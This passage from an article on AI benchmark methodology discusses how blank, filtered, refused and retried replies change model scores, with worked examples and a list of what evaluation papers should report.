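| What the model can do | Fix the cause and rerun, or give the range |
| How often a product returns harmful text | Count it as no harmful text, but separately from written refusals |
| How often the model itself declines | Treat it as missing if a filter or the cap caused it |

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* argues convincingly that someone choosing an API should count refusals, cut-off replies and unreadable answers as failures, because a customer's software can't use them. Requests were resent in its tests after API errors, and the paper reports the error rate separately. A study of reliability would have to count those errors too, since customers also encounter them.

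A researcher who wants to measure ability should first try to remove the cause of the blanks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a test in which models were prompted to reply in the form "ANSWER: X". Foundation-Sec, a model built for cybersecurity, returned nothing for 490 of 500 questions and scored 1.0%, while the median for comparable models was 91.9%. Another model, Gemma 4, often copied the template repeatedly without choosing an answer. Both models' scores mainly reflect the template, and a researcher would learn much more by rewording it than by choosing between the scoring rules.

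In a safety test, the same blank can count as a success. Microsoft's *refusal scorer*, part of a toolkit for safety testing, automatically labels a blocked, empty reply as a refusal, according to its documentation. That makes sense when testing whether a product gave harmful help, but it would be misleading when measuring how the model behaves without the filter, or if the harness had mislabeled a reply that ran out of tokens as blocked.

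Blanks can also improve a score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the net score on AA-Omniscience, a factual test, loses points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. If the grader labels a blank "not attempted", replacing a wrong answer with a blank raises the net score. GDP.pdf, another test on the same leaderboard, counts a missing attempt as zero. A faulty connection could therefore make a model look more careful on AA-Omniscience and less capable on GDP.pdf.

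### What retries can hide

Retrying works well when the blank was caused by a server fault unrelated to the question. It gets an answer to every question, so the final score doesn't leave out whole topics. Retrying causes problems when the blank is part of how the model or the service normally behaves.

Suppose a model gets each question right 50% of the time, gets it wrong 10% of the time and returns a blank 40% of the time. It scores 50% on first attempts. If the harness resends each blank until an answer arrives, the score rises to 83%, because five of every six non-blank answers are right. A second model that always answers and is right 70% of the time would then rank lower, although its users would get more correct answers on the first attempt.

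The 83% is a fair estimate of ability if a random fault caused the blanks. If the model left blanks because it reasoned until it reached the cap, retrying would select the runs in which it finished quickly. The score could then be too high if the model happened to find an easy route to the answer in those runs, or too low if it stopped too soon and guessed.

UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns about this kind of selection, since some inputs may get more chances than others. It advises researchers to check whether retried samples have different results from the rest. *AusClinBench* didn't retry when its software couldn't parse a reply, because it treated these replies as real model behavior. It reports that counting three such replies as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%.

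Artificial Analysis makes up to 30 attempts when an API request fails. If a harness used the same limit for blanks, a prompt that got a blank nine times out of ten would still get an answer about 96% of the time, and readers couldn't detect the problem from the score. The company reviews any question that fails all 30 attempts, and doesn't publish results affected by persistent API failures. It accepts that provider blocks may lower some scores but says the effect isn't material. The effect was clearly material for Fable 5.1 on EnigmaForge, though it may not be in the company's own tests.

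A reasonable compromise is to save every first attempt, give all models the same number of retries, and publish the scores from before and after the retries. If the two scores are close, the retries don't matter much; otherwise, the cause of the blanks needs more attention.

### What a paper should report

The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for evaluating AI are only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES, an international network of government evaluation bodies, asks evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to keep full logs, sort failures into categories and report the uncertainty in their results. It also asks them to record the provider, the model version and whether safeguards were on. The paper does not cover interpretation, so evaluators still have to choose and explain their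 own rule for blanks.

For a benchmark with more than a handful of blanks, a paper should include:

- the number of blanks for each model and topic, with their stop reasons, listed separately from written refusals, cut-off answers and API errors
- the score with blanks counted as wrong, the answered-only score and the highest possible score
- for comparisons, the scores on the questions that every model answered
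- the request settings, the route, the filter settings and the dates of the run
- the rule for retries, how many each model needed and the score on first attempts

Some evaluation software separates blank answers from wrong ones, but its labels need checking. NVIDIA's evaluator counts blanks, refusals, format errors and timeouts separately. It labels an error as a rate limit if the message contains "429" or "rate", but a plain text search for "rate" would also match "failed to generate". Inspect distinguishes a missing answer from a wrong one for each sample, but by default it scores both as zero when it averages repeated runs. A researcher who wants to report blanks has to count them in the individual runs.

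Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 604 of the 800 problems in WirelessMathBench-XL and got 541 right. Its score is 67.6% if the 196 blanks count as wrong and 89.6% if they are excluded. If all the blanks had been correct answers, it would have scored 92.1%. The blanks had no finish reason.
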